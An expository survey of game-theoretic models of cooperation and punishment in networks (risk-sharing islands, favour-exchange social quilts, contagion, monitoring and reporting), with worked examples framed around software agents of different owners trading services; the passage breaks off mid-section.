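An extra link reduces the amount that passes through any one agent, but when punishment is weak it also gives a cheat another way to stay connected to its victim. Bloch and colleagues suggest in a footnote that lines are easier to sustain than stars under weak punishment, since a hub that cheats one partner keeps all the others, while cheating in a line usually cuts the cheat off from a larger group. In this example, however, agents need the same patience to sustain either network, because the agent next to the end of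 a line can also cheat one agent and keep the rest.

### What a link can secure

Bloch and colleagues treat a link as either present or absent, and equal sharing may require transfers of any size across it. In other models, each link has a limited value, such as the worth of a friendship or of future business, which an agent loses if it breaks a promise to that partner. The link then serves as what is often called social collateral. An agent will transfer up to this value, called the link's capacity, but would rather lose the link than transfer more.

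Agents without a direct link can still rely on such collateral if others vouch for them. In Karlan, Mobius, Rosenblat and Szeidl's (2009) model of informal borrowing, the most one agent can borrow from another is the maximum flow between them, which is the largest amount that could travel from one to the other without any link carrying more than its capacity.

Suppose the insurer (D) wants to borrow equipment from the hospital (A) but has no link to it. The network's links have these capacities: AB 4, AC 3, BC 1, BD 2 and CD 5. The maximum flow from D to A is 6. If D doesn't return the equipment, it must pay 2 to B and 4 to C. C passes 1 to B and 3 to A, and B passes 3 to A. No payment exceeds the capacity of the link it crosses, so each agent would rather pay than lose the link.

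D could not borrow equipment worth 7, even though its own links are worth 7 in total and so are A's, because C and D could agree to keep the equipment and share the proceeds. They would lose only their links to A and B, which are worth $3 + 1 + 2 = 6$. The maximum flow along a single chain is the capacity of its weakest link, and the flows along separate chains between the same two agents add up.

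*Consumption Risk-sharing in Social Networks*, by Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl, applies the same idea to insurance. An allocation is enforceable if no group of agents has to transfer more to the rest of the community than the total capacity of the links between the group and the rest. The main theorem shows that this condition applies under two kinds of punishment. In one, a cheat loses only its link with the partner it cheated. In the other, the community ostracises cheats, but groups can cheat together and keep the links among themselves.

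This makes punishment by the whole community look weaker than in the models of the previous section. Suppose the link between A and B is worth 10, and each has a link to C worth 1. If everyone, including B, would cut off A for cheating C, A could credibly promise C as much as 11. But B has little reason to give up its best partner for C's sake. If A and B break with C together, they lose only their two links to C, worth 2 in total, so A can't credibly promise C more than 2. Agents with the same owner might side with one another in this way.

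### How many links leave a group

The number of links between a group and everyone else, relative to the group's size, limits how much help the group can give or receive. Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl call a network expansive if this ratio is high for its groups, and compare three infinite networks. On a line, a connected group has two links to the rest, however large it is. On a grid, a square block of 100 agents has 40 such links. In a branching tree where each agent has three links, a connected group of 100 has 102 links to the rest.

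If agents' incomes are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a group's total income is $\sigma$ times the square root of the group's size, or $10\sigma$ for 100 agents. To offset a shock of that size, each of the group's two outside links on the line would have to carry $5\sigma$, while each of the 40 outside links of a square block on the grid would carry only $0.25\sigma$. For 10,000 agents, the load per link rises to $50\sigma$ on the line but stays at $0.25\sigma$ on the grid, where the block has 400 outside links. Links of moderate value can therefore support very good insurance on a grid, however large the group is.

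Full insurance is harder because it has to work even when every member of a group is unlucky at once. The shortfall then grows in proportion to the group's size. If 10,000 agents each need one unit, every link out of the block on the grid must carry 25 units, while in the infinite tree about one unit per link is enough. Finite trees lack this advantage, because a branch of fifty agents can be connected to the rest by a single link, which must then carry all the branch's outside help. Lines and stars are prone to bottlenecks for the same reason.

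When links can't carry enough for full insurance, agents form connected groups, called risk-sharing islands, that share fully among themselves and only partly with others. Suppose every link in the line A–B–C–D has a capacity of 0.3, and only A and B have income, one hour each. Equal sharing would require B to send C a full hour, but B will send only 0.3, so A and B end up with 0.85 each and C and D with 0.15 each. If A and B had 0.6 hours each and C and D had 0.4, B would need to send only 0.2, and all four could share equally. The islands depend on the night's incomes as well as on the network, and small shocks spread further than large ones.

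Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl mostly take the capacities as given, but they also let agents strengthen links at a cost. When the cost is high, their simulated agents build stronger links on a grid than on a line, which widens the grid's advantage. When the cost is low, this can reverse, because agents that are already well insured gain little from more insurance.

### Evidence from villages in Peru

People in poor villages mainly help relatives, friends and close neighbours. Yet the economist Townsend argued in 1994 that full insurance across a whole village describes consumption surprisingly well, even though statistical tests usually reject it. To reconcile these findings, Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl propose that village networks resemble grids, because people tend to know others nearby in several directions. Local help can then add up to good insurance for the village.

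They examine networks in Peruvian villages and find that they are less expansive than the infinite tree but have the two-dimensional structure needed for the argument. In their map of one community in the Huaraz province, agricultural tools account for 74.3% of the goods that relatives and friends exchanged, and food for 7.0%. About 56% of the transactions were worth 20 soles or less, while 15.9% were worth more than 100.

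This evidence is mainly about the shape of the networks. It makes the explanation possible but doesn't show that villagers kept their promises for fear of losing a friend. The many small transactions could mean that links have limited value, or that villagers rarely need anything larger than a borrowed tool. Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl find less indirect support in Angelucci, Giorgi and Rasul (2012), whose results fit the prediction that a household's consumption moves more closely with that of socially closer households.

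Software agents have no comparable geography. If a marketplace connects most of its agents through a few brokers, a large group of agents may have only one or two links to the rest of the network, however many links the network has in total.

### Sharing with only local information

Agents may insure each other imperfectly because they lack information, as well as because enforcement is limited. Lack of information gives rise to the local rule of Ambrus, Gao and Milán, under which each agent divides its income equally among itself and its direct partners. No agent passes on what it receives from another, so the bottleneck disappears.

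If agents must also have no incentive to break that rule, the problem can move elsewhere. Suppose A and B are the lucky agents one night on the same line, with the incomes and utility of the four-agent example. A gives half its hour to B, while B gives a third of its own to A and a third to C. B would gain 0.62 by keeping everything, compared with 1.04 under equal sharing. Over all possible nights, B would keep its promises at a discount factor of about 0.763.

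A is now the hardest agent to keep cooperating. It gives away half its income and receives only a third of B's, so its average utility is 0.484, not much more than the 0.4 it would have alone. When A is the only lucky agent, it gains 0.59 by keeping the half it owes to B. It will make the transfer only if its discount factor is at least about 0.875, compared with 0.791 under equal sharing. The rule protects the agents in the middle fairly well, but those at the ends gain little by staying.

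How far shocks travel could help distinguish the two kinds of limit. When D has a slightly bad night and enforcement is the problem, the loss can spread along the line until A bears part of it, but if information is the problem, the loss stops at C, however small it is.

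## Favour exchange and the need for common partners

In the insurance models, spare hours can pass through several agents, so an agent benefits from group members it has no link with. Many favours can't be passed on. If the laboratory's agent runs a query on its licensed dataset for the hospital's agent, only the hospital gains. Jackson and colleagues study such favours.

In each period, agents decide which of their links to keep. Then at most one agent needs a favour from one of its partners, and that partner helps or refuses. A refusal ends the link for good. All links are equally valuable, so an agent's future payoff depends only on how many it has. As in the earlier example, doing a favour lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and a link is worth 0.9, so an agent helps only if it would lose at least two links by refusing. The examples below use these numbers unless otherwise stated.

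### The threat of total collapse

Suppose all agents expect one refusal anywhere to end all cooperation. An agent with two links then risks losing 1.8 by refusing, so it helps, while an agent with one link risks only 0.9 and refuses. Any network in which every agent has at least two links can last under this threat, including the square, the square with one diagonal and the complete graph. The threat is also consistent with self-interest, because an agent gains nothing by helping once it expects the others to stop.

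Jackson and colleagues nevertheless reject the threat that one refusal will end all cooperation. If a network consisted of two triangles of agents with no link between them, the threat would mean that a refusal in one triangle ended cooperation in the other, where nobody had lost anything. The members of the second triangle would surely agree to carry on as before, so an agent that foresees this has no reason to fear a total collapse.

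Their alternative is to allow only punishments that the agents would not want to renegotiate. It defines renegotiation-proof networks step by step, starting from the smallest. The empty network is renegotiation-proof because it has no links to protect. A larger network is renegotiation-proof if, after any agent refuses a favour, the agents can settle on a smaller renegotiation-proof network in which the refusing agent has lost enough links to regret its choice. No other renegotiation-proof network that is still available can make some agents better off and none worse off, because the agents would move to that one instead.

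### Following one refusal

In a triangle of A, B and C, suppose A refuses B a favour. Their link disappears, leaving B with only C. B would now lose just 0.9 by refusing C, so C can no longer rely on B. For the same reason, C can't rely on A. Both remaining links end, so A loses two relationships by refusing one favour. The triangle is renegotiation-proof because no part of it can survive without the rest.

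C doesn't need to sacrifice anything to punish A. It stops dealing with A because A no longer has a reason to help. This answers the earlier worry that agents who were not cheated might prefer to ignore the news. But B and C also lose their relationship with each other, even though neither refused to help anyone.

A ring loses all its links in the same way. If A refuses B in the square A–B–C–D, A has only D left and B has only C. D can no longer rely on A, nor C on B, so those links end. C and D then have only each other, and their link ends too. A ring of any size is renegotiation-proof for this reason, but in a ring of ten agents a single refusal ends all ten relationships.

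The complete graph of four agents fails, even though every agent has three links to lose. If A refuses B, the other five links form a square with a diagonal between C and D. That network can't last, because C could refuse D and still keep its links with A and B. But the agents can settle on the square A–C–B–D, without the diagonal. There, A has lost only its link with B, worth 0.9, and has saved a cost of 1, so A refuses.

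B, C and D could instead exclude A and form a triangle, in which each of them would have two links, as in the square. The definition rules this out because the square is better for A and no worse for the others. If the three held a slight grudge against A, they might choose the triangle, and the complete graph would then be stable. The conclusion about dense networks therefore depends on agents forgiving whenever forgiveness leaves them no worse off.

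### Keeping the damage local

Jackson and colleagues add a requirement called robustness against social contagion, because renegotiation-proofness doesn't limit how many innocent agents a refusal harms. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* summarises the requirement as follows: if an agent wrongly drops a link, any further links lost should be among that agent and its direct partners. A triangle meets this requirement because all three agents are direct partners. The square doesn't, because when A refuses B, C loses both its links even though it never dealt with A.

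Suppose A belongs to two triangles, one with B and C and the other with D and a fifth agent, E. If A refuses B, the triangle of A, B and C unravels as before. A keeps its links with D and E, who each still have two links, so their triangle survives. A loses two relationships, which is enough to deter it from refusing. If B refuses C instead, the same three links disappear and D and E again lose nothing, so the network is robust.

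This would matter for software agents, which may fail to respond because of an outage. If partners mistake the outage for a refusal, this network loses three links, however many other triangles A belongs to. A large ring would lose every link.

Jackson and colleagues show that in a robust network every link is supported, meaning that its two agents have a partner in common. A link between agents A and B can last only if both are willing to help, so each must stand to lose at least one more relationship if it breaks. If A and B share a partner C, the triangle collapses and each also loses the link to C. If they have no common partner, B's further loss must involve someone who is not A's partner, so the damage is no longer local. Jackson (2017) lists this kind of support as "favor capital", one of seven forms of social capital, in *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures*.

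Support alone doesn't make a network robust. Every link is supported in both the complete graph of four agents and the square with one diagonal, but neither network is robust when it takes the loss of two relationships to deter an agent from refusing a favour. Jackson and colleagues show that in symmetric settings, where all agents have the same costs, benefits and chances of needing help, the robust networks are exactly the "social quilts", which are sets of cliques joined in a tree-like way. When deterrence requires the loss of two relationships, the cliques are triangles and the network contains no cycle of more than three agents.

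The size of the cliques depends on how many relationships a refusal must put at risk. If requests came half as often, each relationship would be worth 0.45 and an agent would help only if it stood to lose three. The complete graph of four would then be robust, because one refusal would leave two agents with only two links each, too few to sustain cooperation, and the remaining links would fail too. Agents that need one another less can therefore sustain a complete group of four, while agents that deal more often can't because they have a smaller network to fall back on.

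### The same outline as in the insurance model

The quilt consists of cliques joined at single agents, as do the stable networks in the insurance model of Bloch and colleagues when a victim tells only its direct partners. The table compares the insurance model, with patient agents who share equally, to the favour model, with the numbers above.

| Network | Insurance, news travels one link | Favours, threat of total collapse | Favours, renegotiation-proof | Favours, robust |
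|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Star of four | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Triangle | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Square | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Triangle with one agent attached | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Square with one diagonal | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Complete graph of four | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Two triangles sharing one agent | holds | holds | holds | holds |

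In both models, agents lose links as punishment and can't replace them. Both models also rule out long cycles. In the insurance model, the punishment in a ring is too weak to deter cheating, because the cheat stays connected to everyone. In the favour model, the punishment in a ring is strong enough to deter an agent from refusing a favour, but it also ruins agents who had no part in the refusal.

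The insurance and favour models give different results for trees. An agent at the end of a line has only one link. In the insurance model, that link lets it share risk with the whole group, so losing it is a serious penalty. In the favour model, the link brings favours from only one partner, which aren't enough to make helping worthwhile. A star also fails in the favour model, because none of its links is supported by a common partner. If each relationship were valuable enough to last by itself, every network, including trees, would hold in the favour model.

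The cliques in the insurance model can also be any size, because an excluded agent loses everyone in the clique at once. The favour model allows only cliques in which each agent has exactly as many links as it must risk losing by refusing a favour. A marketplace where agents pool or resell capacity is closer to the insurance model, and one where agents perform specific tasks for each other is closer to the favour model.

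Miller and Tan point out that Jackson and colleagues assume public monitoring, where everyone sees what happens on every link, while Bloch and colleagues limit how far news travels. In Miller and Tan's model of restitution, supported links can hold on any network even though agents see only their own dealings. A guilty agent keeps working for its partners, who do just enough in return to make this worthwhile. The innocent agents lose nothing, so the damage doesn't spread. This extra cooperation still requires common partners but not the quilt shape, which suggests that the shape comes from assuming that a refusal ends a relationship for good.

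### Favours in Indian villages

Jackson and colleagues examined favour networks in 75 villages in rural India. *README File for "Social Capital and Social Quilts"* (Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan, 2012) lists the survey questions. Villagers named the people they would ask for kerosene or rice, for a loan of 50 rupees for a day, for advice on a difficult decision, or for help in getting to a hospital. Fifty rupees was about a dollar, in an area where income per head was around three dollars a day or less. Villagers were also asked who visited whom and who went to temple together.

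A network can have high support, meaning that most of its links are supported, without high clustering. If an agent belongs to three triangles that share no other agent, all six of its links are supported. But its six partners form 15 pairs, of which only three are linked, so its clustering is 0.2. The theory predicts high support, but not necessarily high clustering.

Jackson and colleagues found high levels of support in the villages. Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2021), in *The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference*, describe the pattern as high support with low clustering, which Jackson and colleagues take as evidence for their model. The networks leave out people who were not surveyed, some of whom may be common partners, so measured support among the remaining links may be too low but not too high.

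Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan used the same data to ask whether clustering matters too. They treated social contacts as potential monitors and counted a relationship as supported if the two people shared a social contact. Then they compared villagers whose surroundings in the social network resembled simple patterns. Among those with no clustering, villagers with two supported relationships did about as many favours as villagers with one. The estimated difference was between −0.05 and 0.06 favours, depending on how many similar villagers they averaged over. Villagers with three supported relationships and a clustering of 1 did 0.3 to 0.55 more favours than those with two and no clustering.

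This fits poorly with a theory in which only support matters, but the evidence is weak. Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan call the second difference strong evidence, yet its p-value is 0.078, and the test compares five villagers with five others. The villagers with higher clustering also had two social contacts instead of one, and people with more friends may do more favours.

High support has other possible causes. Friends introduce their friends to each other, and relatives and close neighbours tend to know the same people, so triangles would be common even if nobody feared losing a relationship. Jackson and colleagues fitted statistical models that included the distances between households, but they warn that some of the location data probably contained errors, and partners may have more in common than where they live. The survey also recorded whom people said they would ask, rather than actual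 requests and refusals. To test the mechanism, a researcher would need to check whether people refuse more often when they have no common partner, and whether those who refuse someone with whom they share a partner lose that second relationship as well. Laboratory experiments can at least assign the network at random.

The data don't show that the village networks are quilts either. A network can have high support and still contain many long cycles, and in the model, a refusal in such a network could cause losses far from where it happened.

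### When one partner can replace another

Çelebi shows that fixing how often two linked agents need each other, as Jackson and colleagues do, amounts to giving each agent a monopoly on its own type of favour. If only the victim of a refusal punishes it, everyone can cooperate with everyone when a single relationship is worth more than what an agent gives up by doing a favour, and nobody cooperates when it is worth less. Real favour networks usually lie between these extremes. Çelebi reports that in data from 72 Indian villages with an average population above 900, most people have at least one favour relationship but more than 95% have fewer than five.

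In his alternative, any partner may be able to provide a favour. An agent needs one with probability $\alpha$ per period, and each partner is available with probability $p$. If several are available, one of them is chosen at random. An agent's $n$th partner makes a difference only when the other $n-1$ are all unavailable, so its benefit shrinks as $n$ grows. For an agent with $n$ partners who each have $n$ partners themselves, one relationship is worth

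$$\frac{\delta \alpha}{1-\delta}\left[\, b\,p(1-p)^{n-1} - c\,\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{n} \right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the help that the agent would otherwise miss, and the second is the cost of helping this partner in future. In one of Çelebi's examples, $b = 7$, $c = 1$, $\alpha = 0.15$, $p = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.99$. A relationship is then worth about 22.3 to an agent with one partner, 6.0 to an agent with five and 1.08 to an agent with nine. With ten partners it is worth 0.55, which is less than the cost of a favour. If only victims punish, an agent can therefore have at most nine partners, and agents can reach that number without common partners or gossip.

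Agents that are already well connected also have an advantage in the model. An agent with few partners is a greater burden on each of them because it has to ask each one for favours more often. In the same example, the agents can form separate complete groups of ten, eight and four, with no links between the groups. An agent in the group of eight would value a link with an agent in the group of four at about 0.93, so it would refuse to do it a favour. Agents in the smallest group therefore cannot get more than three partners each, even though all the agents are identical.

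Common partners can raise the limit. If an agent with ten partners would lose two of them by refusing a favour to one, its loss would be 1.75, more than three times the value of a single relationship, because the remaining eight are less likely to include someone available. But additional partners also reduce what an outsider can offer. Çelebi finds that whenever community enforcement increases cooperation, it prevents members from forming bilateral relationships with outsiders. He uses this to explain why the Maghribi traders, who punished cheats collectively, had no business associations with traders from other groups.

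A software agent's reason to keep a partner depends largely on the service that partner provides. Many suppliers can provide an hour of processor time, so an agent that refuses the freight company a favour can ask someone else next time. The laboratory's licensed dataset may have no substitute, so an agent that needs it has more reason to keep the laboratory as a partner, even if they have no partners in common.

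## Punishment that spreads without anyone reporting

An agent that has been cheated can spread the punishment without telling anyone. It stops cooperating with its other partners, who then stop cooperating with theirs. Economists call this contagion. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) used it to prove that collective punishment can work among agents that meet at random and never learn what happens in other meetings.

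### Contagion in random meetings

Suppose a marketplace pairs the four agents at random in every period, and each decides whether to help its partner. Helping lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Every agent helps until it sees a refusal, then refuses everyone from then on.

If A refuses B, A meets B again in the next period with probability one third, and neither helps. Otherwise A meets C or D, which knows nothing yet and helps, while B refuses the remaining agent. From then on all four refuse. A therefore receives 3 today and 3 once more at some later date, then nothing. Helping is at least as good when

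$$\frac{b-c}{1-\delta} \ge b + \frac{2\delta b}{3-\delta},$$

which for $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ requires a discount factor of about 0.54. If only B punished A, the threshold would be 0.6, and B would have to recognise A when they met again. Contagion works even if the agents are anonymous.

The threat is credible only if B would actually refuse C, and B may have reason not to. Suppose the benefit is 5 instead of 3, A refuses B in the first period, and B meets C in the second. Helping C would lower B's payoff by 1. But it would also keep C willing to help, and with probability one third B meets C again in the third period, before A or D has refused C. B can then take 5 and give nothing. This chance is worth $5\delta/3$ to B, which exceeds 1 if the discount factor $\delta$ is above 0.6. Agents that patient would rather delay the punishment than pass it on. With a benefit of 5, the threat deters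 A only if the discount factor is at least about 0.38, so the plan works only between 0.38 and 0.6.

Ellison's solution, as Nava describes it, is to soften the punishment until agents are indifferent between helping and refusing while everyone cooperates. Once someone has started refusing, helping is worth less, so a cheated agent prefers to refuse. A random signal that everyone sees can soften the punishment. Suppose the agents have a discount factor of 0.8 and the signal cancels all punishments with probability one half in each period. A punishment then has only a one-half chance of continuing into the next period, so agents weigh its future effects as if the discount factor were 0.4, and the plan works again.

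### One mistake ends everything

Without such a signal, agents using contagion can't tell a cheat from an agent with a broken connection. In the four-agent example, all cooperation ends on average one and a half periods after a single accidental refusal. If each agent fails by accident in 1% of periods, four agents will have their first accident after about 25 periods on average. Among 100 agents, at least one fails in 63% of periods. In *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2012) acknowledges that under punishments of this kind, one instance of shirking eventually destroys all cooperation. He considers this especially serious where helping is sometimes prohibitively expensive.

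Punishing for a fixed number of periods may not solve this problem, because agents with private information may disagree about when the punishment ends. Suppose that in the line A–B–C each agent must treat all its partners alike and punishes a refusal by refusing help for three periods. A refuses by mistake. B starts refusing in the next period and C in the one after, so C is still refusing when B is ready to help again. If B takes C's last refusal for a new offence, the cycle restarts.

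Nava reports three solutions for games of this type. Xue (2004) found punishments of limited length that restore cooperation after any mistake when the network is a line. Cho (2010) did the same for networks without cycles by letting partners talk to each other. Cho (2011) covered every network by adding a public random signal that lets all agents return to cooperation at the same time. For software agents with different owners, the signal could be any public random number that none of the agents controls.

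### How slowly punishment reaches the cheat's partners

On a fixed network, a cheat cares whether it can exploit its other partners before they turn against it, not how soon defection reaches strangers. Ali and Miller (2013), in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, measure this with "viscosity", which is higher when punishment is slower. It is the probability that the cheat meets another partner while that partner is still cooperating, discounted for the time the cheat has to wait.

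In the model, linked agents meet at random times and choose the stakes of each meeting. Each agent sees only its own meetings. If both work at stakes $\phi$, each gets $\phi$. In the main example, an agent that shirks while its partner works gets $\phi + \phi^2$, so the extra gain from shirking grows faster than the benefit of working together. The highest stakes at which agents still work measure how much cooperation a network supports.

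If each pair meets at an average rate of $\lambda = 1$ per month and agents discount the future at a rate of $r = 0.1$ per month, future work with one partner is worth $\lambda\phi/r = 10\phi$. Two agents with no other partners work only if $\phi + \phi^2 \le \phi + 10\phi$, so their stakes $\phi$ can't exceed 10.

An agent A with two partners, B and C, can cheat B today and C at their next meeting if C is still cooperating. Writing $X$ for the viscosity, A keeps working if

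$$(\phi + \phi^2)(1 + X) \le \phi\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda}{r}\right).$$

In the three-agent line with A in the middle, B can't reach C. A is sure to find C cooperative and only has to wait until they meet, so $X = \lambda/(r + \lambda) \approx 0.91$. The highest stakes are again 10, the same as for each pair alone.

In the triangle, A must meet C before B does. Either meeting could happen first, so $X = \lambda/(r + 2\lambda) \approx 0.48$ and the highest stakes rise to about 13.2. If C learned of the cheating at once, $X$ would be 0 and the stakes could reach 20. Contagion in a triangle therefore raises the highest stakes by only about a third as much as public monitoring would, and under this formula greater patience can't raise that share above a third.

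The same calculation for other networks gives the following values.

| Network | Partners per agent | Viscosity | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three (middle agent) | 2 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| Ring of ten | 2 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| Square | 2 | 0.70 | 11.3 |
| Triangle | 2 | 0.48 | 13.2 |
| Complete graph of four | 3 | 0.40 | 16.2 |

In a ring of ten agents, defection has to spread through eight meetings to reach the cheat's other partner, so it almost always arrives too late. Tree networks add nothing to bilateral enforcement here because, as in the favour model, each partner is worth only what it provides itself.

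Ali and Miller conclude that if no agent can have more than $d$ partners, every agent does at least as well in separate cliques of $d + 1$ agents as in any other network. They compare equilibria in which agents keep the same stakes and always work as long as nobody has cheated. In a clique, every partner of the cheat is one meeting away from the victim. The result holds at any level of patience, but the November 2013 draft doesn't finish the proof that cliques have the lowest viscosity. The values for rings and triangles are consistent with that claim.

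Variable stakes also remove the victim's reluctance to pass the punishment on. At stakes of 13.2, B and C work for each other only because each would also lose its relationship with A by shirking, as in the triangle of favours. Once A has cheated B, B no longer has that relationship to lose. B and C could sustain stakes of only 10 by themselves, so B shirks the next time it meets C. Ali and Miller show that in a clique at its highest stakes, shirking after being cheated is an agent's best response whatever it believes about events it hasn't seen.

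*Cooperative networks with robust private monitoring* requires this independence from beliefs, so an agent's strategy must remain optimal whatever it believes about dealings it can't see. In its model, agents invest in links before they start to cooperate. If agents see only their own dealings, the network must have triadic closure, meaning that in many cases two partners of the same agent must also be partners of each other. If strategies only have to be optimal under some consistent set of beliefs, triangles aren't needed, but the paths between partners must be short enough. If agents can also see their partners' other dealings, both requirements permit the same networks as full information does. An owner that can't tell what its agent will infer from a sudden refusal has reason to prefer the stricter requirement.

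### Who observes whom

Agents in Ali and Miller's model can treat each partner differently, but in Wolitzky's model each agent chooses a single contribution in every period, such as the effort it puts into maintaining a shared dataset. Agents see only what their neighbours in the network contribute. Wolitzky finds the most that each agent can be made to contribute, whatever the agents know about who has observed whom. A simple strategy achieves this maximum, in which each agent contributes a fixed amount until it sees a neighbour fall short, then contributes nothing from then on. More elaborate strategies can sometimes do better if agents have the right information, but in his example the increase is from 0.25 to 0.2505.

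Suppose a contribution of $x$ costs its giver $x$ and brings every other agent $\sqrt{x}$. If agent $i$ stops contributing, an agent $d$ links away goes on for $d$ periods before it stops too. Agent $i$ then loses a share $\delta^d$ of what that agent's contributions are worth to it. The highest contributions satisfy

$$x_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \delta^{d(i,j)} \sqrt{x_j},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between $i$ and $j$ on the shortest path. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agents at the ends of the line A–B–C–D each contribute about 0.99 and those in the middle 1.32. In the square everyone contributes 1.56, and in the complete graph 2.25, which is the best amount for the group as a whole.

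Wolitzky proves that an additional link never lowers anyone's highest contribution. Extra links could ruin an insurance network, but here they only help agents learn of a defection sooner. They matter a lot in big groups. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of 101 agents in a ring contributes at most about 321, while the best amount for the group is 2,500. In a complete graph, agents could reach that amount with any discount factor of at least 0.5.

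His centrality result concerns differences within a network. One agent is more central than another if it has at least as many agents within every distance, and those agents are in turn at least as well placed. More central agents contribute at least as much, whatever the discount factor and however benefits depend on contributions. Not every pair can be ranked, however. In a network of two triangles, with one corner of each linked to a seventh agent between them, the linked corners each have three neighbours. The middle agent has only two, but four other agents are two links away from it. At a discount factor of 0.5, the middle agent contributes slightly more than the linked corners, 3.475 against 3.425. At 0.4 it contributes slightly less, because distant punishments count for less.

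Being central can be a disadvantage. In the line of four, the agents at the ends net about 2.30 per period and those in the middle only 1.82, because all receive similar benefits but the middle agents contribute more. An owner might therefore gain by making its agent harder to observe. But Wolitzky shows that if agents benefit only from their neighbours' contributions, no agent gains by cutting a link.

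### Closed groups or wider news

Links can also carry news between agents that do not deal with each other. *Trust in Cohesive Communities* (Balmaceda and Escobar, 2014) models many investors who deal with a single agent that may keep their money. The network connects only the investors. In each period, one randomly chosen investor decides how much to entrust to the agent. The best network depends on how fast news travels among the investors.

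Suppose the hospital (A), the laboratory (B) and the insurer (D) prepay the freight company's agent, C, for processor time. C earns 1 from each honest deal and gains an extra amount equal to the prepayment if it cheats. With a discount factor of 0.9, each customer's future business is worth 3 to C.

Suppose first that news is slow, so that only the victim and its direct partners learn of the cheating. If the three customers form a triangle, C loses all of them by cheating one, so each can safely prepay 9. If they form the line A–B–D, C loses only A and B by cheating A. Their business is worth 6 to C, but A and D can't each safely prepay 6. After A and B leave, C can take another 6 by cheating D, and loses only D's business, worth 3. The prospect of this second theft makes the first one profitable. In the triangle, C can't cheat a second customer, because all three learn of the first theft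 and leave together.

Balmaceda and Escobar prove that equal-sized complete groups, in which all members are linked to each other, are better for every investor and for the agent than any network that contains an incomplete group and gives no investor more links. For example, six investors do better in two triangles than in a ring, although each has two partners in both. But if trust rises steeply enough with each extra partner, a star, in which one investor is linked to all the others and they are linked only to that investor, yields higher total welfare than any other network with the same number of links.

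Now suppose that news reaches everyone connected to the victim, directly or indirectly, before the next deal. A triangle then has one more link than it needs, because two links are enough to inform all three members. With four customers, each customer's business is worth 2.25 to C. If three of them form a triangle and the fourth is alone, the three can each prepay 6.75 and the fourth only 2.25. If three links instead connect all four in a line, everyone can prepay 9. The best networks are therefore minimally connected, meaning that removing any link would cut someone off from the news.

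Sociologists have long disagreed about which network structures best support cooperation. Coleman argued that closed groups create trust because their members can punish a cheat together, while Burt saw the advantage in links that bridge separate groups. Balmaceda and Escobar attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about how news spreads. AI agents could pass a complaint across a whole network in seconds, which favours bridges. But if their owners treat their dealings as confidential, the complaint may reach only direct partners, which favours closed groups.

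### Why extreme patience hides the network

Many theorists instead ask what agents can achieve if they are almost perfectly patient. A folk theorem shows that any combination of payoffs the agents could produce together is then possible in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. These theorems are the basis for Nava's observation that network structure usually makes no difference once agents interact often enough.

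Ali and Miller's example shows why. Suppose the agents want to work at stakes of 12. At a discount rate of 0.1, a triangle can sustain this, but a line, a square or a ring of ten can't. At a rate of 0.05, any two agents can sustain stakes of 20 without help from others, so all four networks succeed. Patience still helps when agents must treat all partners alike and can't rely on pairs, because a patient cheat gains almost nothing from a few extra periods of delay. Structure matters again once the discount factor is fixed, since agents then care how long the punishment takes. The insurance model was an exception because some of the cheat's partners never learned of the cheating.

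A folk theorem still depends on whether information gets through at all. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996) showed that having at least two others observe each agent is enough if the observers can make public announcements, because the community can punish the observers when their accounts conflict. Renault and Tomala (1998) studied agents who communicate only through their actions and care only about their long-run average payoff. They found that a folk theorem then requires the network to stay connected when any one agent is removed.

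These results assume that agents see what their neighbours do. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, assumes that each agent sees only its own payoff, which depends on its own action and those of its neighbours. She also makes the following assumptions:

- The network is connected and everyone knows it.
- Any change in one neighbour's action, with all other actions unchanged, changes the agent's payoff.
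- Agents can send free messages to anyone, privately or publicly, and the recipients of a public message know who else received it.
- The possible payoffs vary enough for the agents to reward and punish each of them separately.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1.

Under these assumptions, the folk theorem holds for every such game if and only if no two agents have the same neighbours, not counting each other.

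In the square, B and D both have A and C as their neighbours. If A's payoff falls, so does C's, and neither can tell whether B or D is responsible. In some games A can't punish one of them without rewarding the other, so either could cheat and leave the others unsure whom to punish. If a fifth agent dealt with B but not with D, its payoff would show which of them had cheated. That agent might lie, but Laclau's strategies also require a cheat to confess in the next period, and the agents decide by majority whom to believe.

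Of the six connected networks of four agents, only the line meets her condition. Every star and every complete graph fails it, and a tree meets it only if its end agents are all at least three links apart. Ali and Miller's cliques do well because each agent knows which partner cheated it, but an agent that sees only a drop in its total payoff has more suspects in a clique and nobody outside the group to clear them. A network that fails the condition can still support cooperation in some games, but there is no guarantee that all the payoffs can be achieved.

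## Whether victims report truthfully

Bloch and colleagues assume that victims of cheating report it truthfully and that the news travels $q$ links, but self-interested agents will report only if they benefit from it. They can hide evidence by staying silent about something that happened, make false accusations by reporting offences that never happened, or erase their records by deleting entries about their own behaviour before others can read them.

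### Why a victim hides the offence

In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) add communication to their earlier model, in which agents meet at random and choose how much effort to make for each other. When two agents meet, each can show the other evidence of its past dealings. An agent can hide dealings but can't invent them, as if every deal produced a receipt signed by both sides, so it can't make false accusations.

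Suppose the hospital (A), the laboratory (B) and the freight company (C) form a triangle, with the same payoffs, meeting rate ($\lambda = 1$ per month) and discount rate ($r = 0.1$) as in the contagion example. An agent gets $a$ from working at effort $a$ and $a + a^2$ from shirking while its partner works. Future work with one partner is worth $\lambda a / r = 10a$.

The highest effort is again $\lambda/r = 10$ if only victims punish, and $2\lambda/r = 20$ if every agent has to disclose everything.

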